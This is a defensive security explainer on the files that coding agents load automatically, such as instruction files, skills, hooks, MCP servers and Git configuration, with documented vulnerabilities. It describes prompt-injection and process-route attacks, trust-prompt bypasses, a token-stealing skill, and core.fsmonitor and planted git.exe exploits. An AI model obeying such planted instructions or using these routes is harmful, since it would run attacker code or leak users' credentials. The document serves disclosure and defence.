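# Security of Configuration, Skills and Extensions That AI Coding Agents Load Automatically

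## What coding agents load from a project without being asked

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot or Google's Gemini CLI, is a program that lets a language model read and edit a project's files and run commands on a computer. Developers start an agent inside a project folder, usually their own copy of a shared Git repository, and type requests in ordinary language. Before the first request, the agent searches the folder for files with particular names and acts on some of them. These files can contain standing instructions for the model or commands for the computer to run. Anyone who can write to the project can write these files, so opening an unfamiliar project with a coding agent carries a security risk.

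### Model, harness and discovered files

Every coding agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, including requests to read a file or run a command. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that finds files, builds the prompt, starts processes and asks the user for permission. Lindley's *AI harness engineering compatibility matrix* uses "harness" more broadly, for "everything around the model", including instructions and hooks. The narrower sense suits a security review better because it separates the vendor's program from files that a stranger may have written.

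In automatic discovery, the harness finds and loads files by name or location without the user naming them. The simplest of these is an instruction file, a text file whose contents the harness gives to the model as standing instructions, such as "use tabs" or "run the tests before finishing". Many agents use the file name AGENTS.md. Crosley's *Codex CLI Guide 2026* lists Codex, Cursor, Copilot, Gemini CLI and several others that read this format, and cites the format's website, which counts more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. Claude Code is not on that list and uses CLAUDE.md instead. Some of the listed agents also have their own formats, such as Gemini CLI's GEMINI.md or Cursor's rules folder inside `.cursor`.

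A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file of instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts beside it. In some agents, a skill can contain dynamic context, meaning commands that the harness runs, inserting their output before the model sees the skill. Settings files hold the harness's options, such as which commands it may run without asking and which environment variables it passes on. They can also define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session.

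An MCP server gives the agent tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The agent connects to remote servers over the network. A local server is a process that the harness starts on the user's computer.

Other additions have to be installed. A plugin is a bundle that can add skills, hooks, commands and MCP servers to an agent in one step. An editor extension is a program that a user adds to a code editor and that runs with the editor's rights. Careful teams pin both, fixing each one to an exact reviewed version. A project can still influence what a user installs. Anthropic lets a project's shared settings file enable plugins and declare the marketplaces that supply them, although a declared marketplace has no effect until the user trusts the folder. The harness shows a trust prompt for this when someone first opens the folder.

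### Two routes to harm

A hostile project file can do damage by two routes, and a protection against one often does nothing about the other.

On the text route, the model reads the file's contents. Prompt injection is an outsider's attempt to make a model follow their instructions by putting text where the model will read it. Several safeguards can still prevent harm. The model may refuse the hostile instruction. The harness may require the user's approval before it runs the requested command. A sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can read, write or contact, may block the command's effect.

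On the process route, the harness starts a program because of what a file contains, without calling the model. Training a model to resist prompt injection therefore has no effect on this route.

*Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026), from Datadog Security Labs, demonstrates both routes with a skill the researchers found in circulation. (Datadog sells runtime protection for coding agents.) The skill offered users a place on a leaderboard, and its instructions directed the agent to upload the user's GitHub access token. The researchers redirected the upload to their own domain and ran the skill in Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which spotted the theft and refused. They then moved the theft into dynamic context, so the harness ran the commands before the model read the skill. The model again refused to execute the skill, but the token had already been uploaded.

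With the later Opus 4.7, Claude Code consistently ran the original, text-only skill that it had refused in the first test, without identifying the theft. Both models are now old, and neither result predicts what a current model will do. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, the harness still checks these commands against the permission rules, then runs them before sending the skill to the model.

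A project can start a process without a skill. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) demonstrates this in Codex and Claude Code. The Codex project declared a local MCP server, which Codex started once the user trusted the folder, before anyone had typed a request. Claude Code automatically runs Git at startup to gather information about the repository. An environment setting in the project changed where the computer looked for `git`, so it ran a file from the repository instead.

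The routes can also interact. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex adds the plain-text output of a session-start hook to the model's context, so a process started by the hook can add text that the model reads. A permission rule in a settings file can also approve a command in advance, and a model that obeys a hostile instruction file may then run that command without the harness prompting anyone for approval.

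### Which files load, and when

Codex rebuilds its standing instructions at the start of every run, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It first looks for a global file in the user's home folder, then searches each folder from the project root, normally the one that contains `.git`, down to the folder where the user started it. It takes at most one file from each folder, preferring AGENTS.override.md to AGENTS.md, and stops adding files when their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Instructions closer to the working folder come later in the prompt and override earlier ones. A configuration key can add other file names to the search, such as TEAM_GUIDE.md, so an inspection that looks only for AGENTS.md can miss an instruction file.

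Project settings and hooks are subject to a stricter check. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that Codex ignores a project's `.codex` folder until the user trusts the project. That folder can hold settings, hooks, command rules and, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, definitions of local MCP servers, including the command that starts each one. AGENTS.md and the skills folder are outside `.codex`, and OpenAI does not list them among the things Codex ignores in an untrusted project. Declining trust may therefore stop the project's hooks and MCP servers from running but still let Codex load its AGENTS.md and skills.

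According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's command-line version loads hooks from machine-wide policy, the user, the project and plugins, combines them, and runs every one that matches. *Config Files That Run Code*, a June 2026 analysis by SafeDep, a firm that sells supply-chain security tools, lists Cursor and Gemini CLI among the products whose configuration files can contain a shell command. Agents and editors run such a command when someone opens the folder or starts a session, in most cases after a single trust prompt. SafeDep's example is a real attack by the Miasma worm, which put the same launch command into seven kinds of configuration file across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and three package managers, and affected 121 repositories.

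Any contributor to the project can write most of these files. A contributor here is anyone whose change reaches the user's copy of the project, whether a colleague with commit rights, someone whose pull request was merged, or a stranger who sent the whole folder.

| Agent | File and location | Who can write it | When it takes effect | Route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md`, in the project root or subfolders | Contributors | Root file at session start; nested files on demand | Text | Anthropic |
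| Claude Code | `.claude/settings.json` | Contributors | At session start and again after most edits; allow rules and most environment values wait for trust | Process | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | `.claude/settings.local.json` | The user, and the harness when it saves an approval | As above, but allow rules do not wait for trust while Git does not track the file | Process | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | `.mcp.json` | Contributors | When the harness connects to a server in the file | Process, if the server is local | Anthropic |
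| Claude Code | `.claude/skills/<name>/SKILL.md` | Contributors | Description at session start, body on use; nested skills later | Text, and process through dynamic context | Anthropic |
| Codex | `AGENTS.md` or `AGENTS.override.md`, from the root to the working folder | Contributors | Start of each run | Text | OpenAI |
| Codex | `.codex/config.toml`, local MCP servers | Contributors | After trust: before the first prompt, or at the first tool call if a tool list is cached | Process | Datadog Security Labs, Crosley |
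| Codex | `.codex/hooks.json`, or hooks in `.codex/config.toml` | Contributors | At the hook's moment, after trust and a review of the exact hook | Process | OpenAI |
| Codex | `.agents/skills/<name>/SKILL.md` | Contributors | Name and description at start, body on use | Text | OpenAI |
| Cursor | `AGENTS.md` | Contributors | When the agent builds its prompt | Text | Crosley |
| Cursor | Configuration under `.cursor` | Contributors | On opening the folder or starting a session | Text or process, depending on the file | SafeDep |
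| Copilot | `AGENTS.md` | Contributors | When the agent builds its prompt | Text | Crosley |
| Copilot CLI | `.github/hooks/*.json` | Contributors | At the hook's moment | Process | GitHub |
| Gemini CLI | `AGENTS.md` | Contributors | When the agent builds its prompt | Text | Crosley |
| Gemini CLI | `.gemini/settings.json` | Contributors | Session start | Process | SafeDep |
| Visual Studio Code | `.vscode/tasks.json` | Contributors | On opening a trusted folder, if the task asks for it | Process | Datadog Security Labs |

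The names of the files that agents load, and when they load them, change between versions. Vaughan notes in *Skills & AGENTS.md* that on 19 May 2026 Google announced a move from Gemini CLI to a successor, Antigravity CLI. The successor may not read the same files, so a reviewer should check its manual.

In November 2026, Codex changed when it starts optional local MCP servers. From version 0.172.0, Crosley reports, it starts such a server only when the model first calls one of the server's tools, provided that Codex has a cached list of those tools. A server in a newly cloned project should have no cached list, so Codex probably still behaves as Datadog found when it first opens the project. Since version 0.169.0, headless runs (agent sessions with no person present, as on a build server) leave project configuration and MCP servers off in untrusted folders unless the operator passes a flag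 to trust the folder.

Loading continues after a session starts. Claude Code watches its settings files and skill folders and applies most changes without a restart. A developer who pulls a colleague's commits can therefore change the agent's configuration while it is working.

### Scopes and precedence

A scope is where a setting comes from: the project, the user's own folder or the organisation's managed policy. When two scopes set the same option, the harness follows a fixed order of precedence. In Claude Code, managed settings rank highest, followed by command-line options, `.claude/settings.local.json` (one user's preferences for one project), the shared `.claude/settings.json`, and `~/.claude/settings.json` (the user's settings for all projects). For Codex, Vaughan (2026) gives this order, from highest to lowest: command-line flags, the selected profile (a named set of options), the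 project's `.codex/config.toml`, the user's configuration, the system-wide file and the built-in defaults. If a project has several `.codex/config.toml` files, the one nearest to the working folder takes precedence.

Project settings override user settings in both products. This lets teams apply one shared configuration to everybody, but it also means that a stranger's repository, once trusted, can override a preference that a developer set for every project. In Codex, the system-wide file, `/etc/codex/config.toml`, also ranks below the project settings and supplies only defaults, which an administrator could miss. Rules that users and projects must not change belong in `requirements.toml`, which can, for example, force hooks off or permit only the administrator's own.

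Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both ignore the most dangerous options when a project file sets them. In Claude Code, a project file can't turn on `bypassPermissions` or `auto`, two modes that reduce the number of permission prompts. Before version 2.1.257, any settings file could turn on `bypassPermissions`. Codex ignores project keys that would redirect credentials, change how the user signs in to a model provider, or run notification commands, and it prints a warning when it finds one.

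For some settings, agents combine the entries from every scope instead of using only those from the highest. Claude Code merges permission rules this way, so a project can add an allow rule to the user's own list. Codex likewise runs all matching hooks from every layer. To find out what an agent will do, a reviewer therefore has to collect the entries from every scope.

### Where skills come from, and how they load

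Anthropic lists four main sources of Claude Code skills: enterprise, personal, project and plugin. Enterprise skills come with an organisation's managed settings, personal skills are in `~/.claude/skills`, and project skills are in `.claude/skills` inside the repository. If skills from these three sources share a name, the enterprise skill overrides the personal one, and the personal one overrides the project one. Settings differ in that project settings override user settings. Plugin skills have the plugin's name as a prefix, so they cannot collide with the others.

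Codex looks for skills in `.agents/skills` in the repository and in the user's home folder, and then in an administrator's folder. It also ships with its own skills. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex does not merge two skills with the same name. Both can appear in the menu, and the user has to tell them apart.

Claude Code loads skills from the folder where the user starts it and from every parent folder up to the repository root. It loads skills from lower folders only when the model first reads or edits a file there, and they then stay available for the rest of the session. A single package in a large repository can therefore add skills that a check of the root folder will not find. Codex similarly scans upwards from the working folder.

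When a user adds an outside folder to Claude Code with the `--add-dir` option, Claude Code also loads that folder's skills, custom commands and subagents (helper agents with their own instructions). Users who only want the agent to read the folder's code may not expect this. The similar settings key `permissions.additionalDirectories` grants only file access.

A SKILL.md file begins with a short block of labelled fields, the frontmatter, between two lines of three hyphens. The instructions follow as ordinary text. Here is a complete and harmless one:

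```
---
name: api-errors
description: Use when changing an error response in the parcel API.
---
Return errors as JSON with the fields "code" and "message".
Run the tests in services/api/tests when you have finished.
```

The harness loads a skill in stages to save space in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Customization*, Codex starts with the name and description, reads the whole SKILL.md when it chooses the skill, and reads reference files or runs scripts only when it needs them. Claude Code likewise shows the model a list of descriptions first and adds a skill's body when the skill is used. The user can choose a skill by typing its name, or the model can choose one when a request seems to match its description.

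A skill's description therefore deserves as much suspicion from a reviewer as its body. The description normally reaches the model in every session, even if nobody uses the skill, and Claude Code allows up to 1,536 characters of it by default. A skill's author can ask that the model not invoke it, but the setting differs by product. Claude Code reads a frontmatter field, `disable-model-invocation`, while Codex reads a policy entry in a separate file, `agents/openai.yaml`.

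An agent can be led to use a skill by its name alone. Since version 2.1.286, if a project has a skill called `verify` or `simplify` when a session starts, Claude Code's default instructions tell the model to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. Adding a skill with either name therefore adds a step to other people's commits.

The products also handle permissions differently. In Claude Code, a frontmatter field called `allowed-tools` lets the model use the listed tools without asking, from the moment someone invokes the skill until the user's next message. Despite its name, the field does not restrict the skill to those tools, and every other tool stays available under the usual rules. Anthropic warns that the field applies even in a headless run in a folder that the user has never trusted. The user's deny and ask rules still override it, and since version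 2.1.282 an organisation that accepts only managed permission rules can have Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills.

OpenAI's description of the format for Codex contains no such field. Codex has a separate approval category for skill scripts, which a user can set to reject automatically. The same SKILL.md can therefore grant broad permissions in one agent and none in another, so a team that uses both has to review it assuming the broader permissions apply.

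A Claude Code skill can also contain more than instructions. Its frontmatter can define hooks, which stay active from the skill's first use until the session ends. A skill folder that contains a plugin manifest loads as a plugin, with its own MCP servers and hooks. A project's skill folder can load this way only after the user has accepted the trust prompt.

### A take-home exercise, file by file

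Suppose a job applicant receives a programming exercise as a Git repository. Attackers used this setup in the Contagious Interview campaign. According to Datadog, which draws on Microsoft's description, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task from it. The repository below is harmless, but its files work through the same mechanisms.

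```
parcel-tracker/
  AGENTS.md
  .claude/settings.json
  .mcp.json
  .vscode/tasks.json
  services/api/routes.js
  services/api/.claude/skills/api-errors/SKILL.md
```

Setting aside Git's own configuration, which is a separate hazard, cloning copies the files without running any of them. The applicant then opens the folder in Visual Studio Code and chooses to trust it when prompted. `tasks.json` contains a task set to run when the folder opens, so the editor starts it before any coding agent is involved, and a preview of the documentation appears.

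Next the applicant starts Claude Code in the top folder. `settings.json` contains a rule that forbids reading a file of sample passwords, a rule that allows `npm test` to run without asking, and a hook that prints the time limit for the exercise when the session starts. Claude Code applies the first rule immediately, but the second only after the applicant trusts the folder. The hook runs without the model having to invoke it. Unlike Codex, Claude Code does not require a separate review of each hook.

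`.mcp.json` names a local server, a small program that lets the agent query a sample database. When Claude Code connects to the server, it starts the program as a process on the applicant's computer. The model can see the server's tools and decide whether to use them only after the program has started, so the program runs even if the model never queries the database.

For the first half hour, the applicant works on the front page and the nested skill is not used. The applicant then asks the model to fix an error message, and the model opens `services/api/routes.js`. That first read in the folder makes the `api-errors` skill available and adds its description to the model's list. The description fits the request, so the model invokes the skill, which adds the body to the conversation. If the body had contained dynamic context commands, the harness would have run them at this point, long after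 the applicant answered the last trust prompt.

The starting folder also affects what loads. If the applicant had launched Claude Code inside `services/api`, the skill would have been available from the beginning, but the shared settings file would not have loaded. Claude Code searches parent folders for skills but reads the shared settings file only from the session's working folder.

The project's `AGENTS.md` contains instructions to use tabs and write short functions. It has no automatic effect in Claude Code, whose instruction file is `CLAUDE.md`. Codex, by contrast, gives `AGENTS.md` to the model before any work begins, but does not look for settings, servers or skills under the names that Claude Code uses. A repository can carry both sets of files, with harmless contents in one and harmful contents in the other. A reviewer therefore needs to know which agents the team runs, and it is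 safest to assume that someone will open the project in each of them.

### The same problem in editors and build tools

Editors and build tools let project files run commands long before coding agents existed. Package managers such as npm run a package's own scripts during installation, and SafeDep's list of seven launchers includes npm, Composer and Bundler. Shared task and debugging setups in editors were convenient but carried the same risk, because a folder could start a program on the computer of anyone who opened it.

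Microsoft added Workspace Trust to Visual Studio Code in 2021. The editor asks whether the user trusts a folder's authors, and until the user says yes, it works in a restricted mode that disables or limits tasks, debugging, some project settings and many extensions. The feature was meant to let people read and edit unfamiliar code without the folder's contents causing any code to run.

Coding agents have adopted the question, but it suits them less well. The editor's restricted mode relies on reading being harmless, which is true when a person reads the files. A model may follow the text it reads as instructions, so blocking the project's processes addresses only part of the risk.

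## Opening an unfamiliar repository before any consent is given

A trust prompt protects a user only if nothing in the project takes effect before the user answers. This is hard to arrange because the harness has to start up, work out which folder it is in and read some settings before it can show the prompt. If any of that work depends on a file from the project, the file's author has already influenced the user's computer by the time the user can refuse trust.

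Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers found this mistake in most of the well-known coding agents. Vendors have since fixed most of the flaws, but one reappeared in a later version.

### Project settings that took effect too early

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe two such flaws that they found in Claude Code. The earlier one involved MCP servers. Claude Code normally asks before it starts the servers in a project's `.mcp.json`, but `enableAllProjectMcpServers` skips that question for every server in the file, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` skips it for servers listed by name. Teams use these settings to share tools without each person setting them up. Claude Code accepted both settings from the project's own `.claude/settings.json`, so a stranger could put a launch command and the approval for it in the same repository.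 In the researchers' test, the command ran as soon as they started Claude Code and opened a calculator on top of the unanswered trust prompt.

They reported the flaw on 3 September 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 22 September by blocking project servers until the user approves them, regardless of the project's settings. Anthropic published the flaw on 3 October as CVE-2025-59536, its identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

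Nizry, who works for Sonar, a seller of code-analysis tools, reports in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that other entries in the same settings file also took effect before the prompt. One of them, `apiKeyHelper`, names a script that supplies the user's API key, and Claude Code ran that script at startup. A hook could also run before the prompt. By 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71, Anthropic had changed Claude Code so that both ran only after the prompt.

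The other Check Point flaw, CVE-2026-21852, leaked the user's API key without running any command from the project. The environment variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` sets the address where Claude Code sends its requests, and a project's settings file could change it. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust prompt. Every one carried the API key, which identifies an account and lets anyone who has it run up charges. Some also appeared to contain file names and recent commit messages from the repository. An outsider who put their own server's address in the settings file would receive all this as soon as someone started Claude Code in the project.

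The attack could also affect the victim's colleagues. Anthropic groups API keys into workspaces with shared file storage, and Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that one stolen key gave access to files other developers had uploaded. They reported the flaw on 28 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 28 December by delaying all network requests until the user consents, and disclosed the flaw publicly on 21 January 2026. Going by these dates, any version released since the start of 2026 should contain both Check Point fixes.

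CVE-2026-33068, which Anthropic disclosed in March 2026, let a project bypass Claude Code's trust prompt. Claude Code determined its permission mode from the settings files, including the project's, before deciding whether to show the prompt, so a project that selected `bypassPermissions` opened without it. Anthropic corrected the order in version 2.1.53. Version 2.1.257 later banned project files from selecting that mode, which is a stronger protection because it does not depend on the order of the startup steps.

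A hostile repository could also bypass Claude Code's trust prompt through a Git file called `commondir`. Git allows one repository to have several working folders, and `commondir` records where their shared data is. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), Claude Code used this file to decide whether the user already trusted a folder, but did not check the file's contents. An attacker who knew or guessed the path of a folder the victim had already trusted could point the file there. The flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, and Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.84.

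### Git commands that run before the prompt

Like Claude Code, other agents run Git at startup to find out which branch the project is on and which files have changed. Git reads some of its options from `.git/config` inside the repository, and several of those options name a program for Git to run. One is `core.fsmonitor`, a performance setting for large repositories. Its value is a helper command that reports changed files. Git runs this command during everyday operations such as `git status` and `git diff`, so a stranger who wrote `.git/config` also chose what Git runs.

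This risk is older than coding agents. justinsteven's *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* described it in 2022 as a consequence of Git's features, not a bug in Git. On that view, responsibility falls on any program that automatically runs Git in a folder from an unknown source. Microsoft had already fixed the problem in Visual Studio Code 1.63.1 (CVE-2021-43891), and JetBrains fixed it in version 2021.3.1 of its editors (CVE-2022-24346). Visual Studio Code now waits for the user to trust a folder before it runs any Git command there.

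Claude Code ran `git status` before its trust prompt until version 2.0.34, released in November 2025. Nizry examined version 2.0.50 and found that it still ran five other Git commands before the prompt. One of them, `git log`, could start a program named in the repository's configuration if the configuration also turned on signature checking. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.71.

On 1 September 2026, the security firm Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight findings in seven agents, based on Git configuration. The agents are Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, goose, Hermes Agent, Alibaba's Qwen Code and xAI's Grok Build. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the commands ran with the user's rights, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. Neither safeguard applied, because the harness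 had started Git without a request from the model.

Manifold retested the agents on the day it published, and four of the eight findings still worked. The table gives each finding's status on that day and its latest known status.

| Agent | When the repository's command ran | Versions | Status on 1 September 2026 | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goose | During `goose review`, before any contact with the model | All before 1.44.0 | Fixed | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
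| Codex | While collecting Git information about the folder | Command line: 0.102.0 to 0.130.0; desktop apps also affected | Fixed | Fixed in command line 0.131.0, macOS app 26.519.22136 and Windows app 26.519.21041 |
| Cursor | During background Git calls | No version range published | Fixed | Fixed, without an advisory |
| Claude Code, at startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Confirmed on 2.1.193 | Fixed | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
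| Claude Code, `claude ultrareview` | Before the trust prompt appeared | Confirmed on 2.1.252 | Open | Treat as open |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | 0.18.2 to 0.21.0 | Open | Fixed in commit f6234d0 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user signed in | Confirmed on 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 | Open | Treat as open |
| Grok Build | At the first keystroke | Confirmed on 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 | Open | Treat as open |

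VulnCheck's advisory *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* describes the fix for Hermes Agent and places the trigger at the user's first message, slightly later than Manifold does. It identifies the fix by commit rather than release number, so users need to confirm that their copy includes that commit.

Other sources support Manifold's findings. The goose project published its own advisory in August, which OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI published three catalogue entries for Codex on the same day as GitSpawn and credited three unrelated research groups. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting Remote Code* (2026) links one of the three, CVE-2026-19593, to a finding from the Pwn2Own hacking contest. But there is little evidence of real attacks. In early September, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), which covers the `core.fsmonitor`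 flaw in Codex, recorded only a demonstration, and the flaw was not on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

### Why the flaw returned in Claude Code

Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running `git status` before the prompt in November 2025, yet Manifold found the same startup behaviour in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), a developer's account of the disclosure, offers a plausible explanation. Visual Studio Code delays every Git command until the user trusts the folder. Claude Code instead removes dangerous options from individual Git calls, so each new feature that calls Git must remove them too. The `claude ultrareview` command, which sends code to a paid cloud review, arrived in version 2.1.111, after the earlier fixes. Manifold used a different Git option, which the review command did not remove and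 Manifold has not named.

OpenAI's three entries illustrate the same difficulty, because each concerns a different Git option: the `core.fsmonitor` helper, the folder where Git looks for its own hooks, and a filter that Git applies to files. Waiting to run Git until the user consents covers all of them, including options that nobody has thought of yet. Removing options one by one still helps because it protects a user who trusts a project without reading its Git configuration, so an agent would ideally do both.

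Users can't rely on release notes to tell which versions are safe. paddo read Claude Code's changelog entries for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version up to early September, and found no mention of Git or the trust prompt. He also tested version 2.1.259 with a harmless helper that wrote the time to a file. A plain `git status` triggered the helper, but Claude Code did not. The test used a headless run and covered only the startup flaw, not `claude ultrareview`.

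### What a clone copies and what an archive copies

The GitSpawn attacks do not work through an ordinary clone. `git clone` downloads the project's commits and creates a new `.git` folder with a new configuration file. Neither it nor a later `git fetch` or `git pull` copies the sender's `.git/config`. A project shared through a zip archive, shared drive, synchronised folder or USB stick can include the sender's entire `.git` folder.

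If the job applicant from the earlier example clones the exercise from a link, the recruiter has no control over the applicant's Git configuration. But a zip of the recruiter's working folder may include Git configuration that the recruiter wrote. Either way of sharing the exercise would look normal to an applicant. Archives that a hosting site generates for download are usually safer because they normally leave out `.git`.

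In a freshly cloned project, `.git/config` looks much like this, with small differences between operating systems:

```
[core]
	repositoryformatversion = 0
	filemode = true
	bare = false
	logallrefupdates = true
[remote "origin"]
	url = git@code.example:team/parcel-tracker.git
	fetch = +refs/heads/*:refs/remotes/origin/*
[branch "main"]
	remote = origin
	merge = refs/heads/main
```

Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* quotes Manifold's advice to inspect `.git/config` in any repository that arrives as files, and to treat every setting that names a program as one that can run it. Inspection is weaker than a fresh clone because Git has many such settings and a configuration file can load more from another file.

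A clone still copies every file that the project tracks, including `.claude/settings.json` and `.mcp.json`, so cloning would not have stopped either of the Check Point attacks. A clone can also copy Git configuration if the project contains an embedded bare repository, which is a folder that Git recognises as a repository by its contents even though it isn't named `.git`. Git reads that configuration if somebody runs it inside the folder. Starting the agent in the top folder of a new clone, rather than in an unfamiliar subfolder, usually avoids this.

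Git 2.38 added the `safe.bareRepository` setting to deal with embedded repositories, but it does not make a received archive safe. grith, which sells a security proxy for coding agents, tested the setting on Git 2.43.0 with a hostile `.git/config`. Git still ran the helper program set in `core.fsmonitor`, and only blanking that value stopped it.

### Programs named git in the project folder

On Windows, a cloned repository can contain the hostile program itself. When software starts `git` without giving its full path, Windows may search the current folder before the folders where programs are normally installed. If it does, and the current folder is a project containing `git.exe`, that file runs instead of Git. Git Credential Manager Core had the same weakness in 2020 (CVE-2020-26233).

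Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) describes how Cursor ran a `git.exe` from the top folder of a repository when the user opened it, then ran the file again at intervals while the project stayed open. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, reported the flaw in December 2025, last confirmed it on version 3.2.16, and published the details on 14 July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) records the flaw.

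Cursor at first declined to treat the behavior Mindgard reported as a vulnerability. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), the company argued that customers decide which repositories to open, and recommended Workspace Trust to anyone who works with potentially malicious ones. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that Mindgard had not tested whether Cursor looked for Git before or after the Workspace Trust check, so nobody had shown that the recommendation would help. In August 2026, Cursor changed the editor to start Git from a verified full path and reject any copy in the open folder. It tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

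Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber found the same weakness in GitHub Copilot's command-line version, Gemini CLI and the Codex desktop app (*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, 2026). The researchers work for Cymulate, which sells tools for simulating attacks. Copilot ran the planted file before it showed its trust prompt. As of 4 June 2026, GitHub had paid a bounty but rated the flaw low and committed to no fix, and Google had accepted the report but not released a patch. OpenAI had closed the report, reasoning that an attacker who can replace `git.exe` already has access to the computer. Windows users are safer assuming that all three agents still behave this way unless the vendor has said otherwise. The researchers also found that Cursor's command-line agent could run a planted `npx.exe`. Cursor describes its August fix as covering the editor, so the command-line agent may still be vulnerable.

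OpenAI's objection doesn't apply to the attack that the researchers reported, which needs only a repository that the victim will clone. The attacker doesn't replace the installed copy of Git or need access to the computer. Cursor's argument about shared responsibility is stronger, since users do choose what they open, and it fits a folder that the user has already trusted. But people often open an unfamiliar project to decide whether to trust it, and they can't do that safely if the tool runs the project's programs first.

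### Opening the project for the first time

Some hooks and MCP servers start as soon as the user consents, so users should look through a repository before running the agent in it.

1. **Update the agent.** Do this from an empty folder, because starting an outdated agent inside the project may trigger the flaw that the update would fix. The minimum versions are 2.1.257 for Claude Code, 0.131.0 for the Codex command line, 3.13.25 for Cursor and 1.44.0 for goose, and the newest release is a better choice. Until Qwen Code, Grok Build and `claude ultrareview` have confirmed fixes, use them only on fresh clones.

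2. **Make a fresh clone.** Leave out submodules, which are other repositories that the project pulls in, until you have seen what they are. If the sender offers an archive, ask for a repository address instead. If an archive is all there is, extract it on a disposable machine and delete the `.git` folder before running anything there. This loses the project's history but also removes the sender's Git configuration. Do not change into the extracted folder in a terminal that displays the current branch, because many such terminals run Git to find it.

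3. **Read the project in a tool that executes nothing.** The hosting site's web page is a good choice, because the project's files never reach the computer. For a local copy, use a plain text viewer with no Git features. A code editor in restricted mode is less certain. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-44465*, the Zed editor ran the `core.fsmonitor` helper even in a folder opened as untrusted, until version 0.227.1.

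4. **Look for anything that could act early.** Open the agents' settings files, in subfolders as well as the top one, and look for server approvals, changed service addresses, permission modes and commands. On Windows, also look for programs such as `git.exe`, `npx.exe`, `node.exe`, `where.exe` and `which.exe` in the top folder, where a source project has no reason to keep them. If one is there, do not open the folder in an agent or editor.

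## Deciding whether to trust a folder

Current versions of most coding agents run nothing from a project until the user trusts the folder. That one decision can start hooks and MCP servers, change which programs the agent runs, and approve some of the model's commands in advance. Most trust prompts list few of these effects, and Anthropic and the security company Adversa AI disagree about whether users who accept them have really consented.

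### Hooks that ran after "Yes, proceed"

The first flaw that Donenfeld and Vanunu reported in Claude Code, in July 2025, involved the decision to trust a folder. They edited a project's `.claude/settings.json` to add a hook that would open the calculator at the start of a session. When they started Claude Code in the folder, a dialog asked whether they trusted its files and mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They chose "Yes, proceed", and the calculator opened immediately.

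They had expected another approval prompt, because Claude Code asked for explicit approval when the model wanted to run a shell command. But that check covered only the model's requests, so it didn't apply to hooks, which the harness ran itself.

Anthropic changed the warning but left the hooks as they were. In the advisory, which appears in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), Anthropic conceded that the warning "did not properly document" that answering "yes" let Claude Code execute files without further confirmation. Anthropic finished the new warning on 26 August 2025. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 @anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists all versions before 1.0.87 as affected and rates the severity as high.

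The new dialog explained that commands in `.mcp.json` might run and stressed the risk of proceeding. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this would make users much harder to fool, so they looked for a way to run commands before anyone answered the dialog, which led them to the self-approving MCP servers. For hooks, however, the update changed only the dialog's wording. Accepting it in a current version still lets a project's session-start hooks run without further confirmation.

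### What a "yes" covers in Claude Code today

Anthropic's *Settings reference* and its documentation for MCP servers describe several things that a project can do once the user trusts it.

| Entry in the project | What Claude Code does with it | Separate approval |
|---|---|---|
| `hooks` | Runs commands at set moments, such as session start | No |
| A local server in `.mcp.json` | Starts the server's program on the user's computer | Yes, unless the project's settings approve the server |
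| `headersHelper` for a remote server in `.mcp.json` | Runs a command that produces sign-in details for the connection | None documented beyond the server's own |
| `env` | Sets environment variables for the session and the programs it starts | No |
| `permissions.allow` | Lets the model use the listed tools without asking | No |
| `statusLine` and `fileSuggestion` | Runs a command to draw the status line or suggest file names | None documented |

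The `headersHelper` entry can attach a local command to a remote server, so a reviewer who skips remote servers on the assumption that they run nothing locally could miss it. Anthropic withholds credential variables such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` from a helper that a project supplies, but the helper still runs on the user's computer and may find credentials in files.

Changing the permission mode offers little protection against these entries. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model blocks agent actions it judges unsafe. In manual mode, the user approves sensitive actions. Neither check covers hooks and servers, which the harness starts itself.

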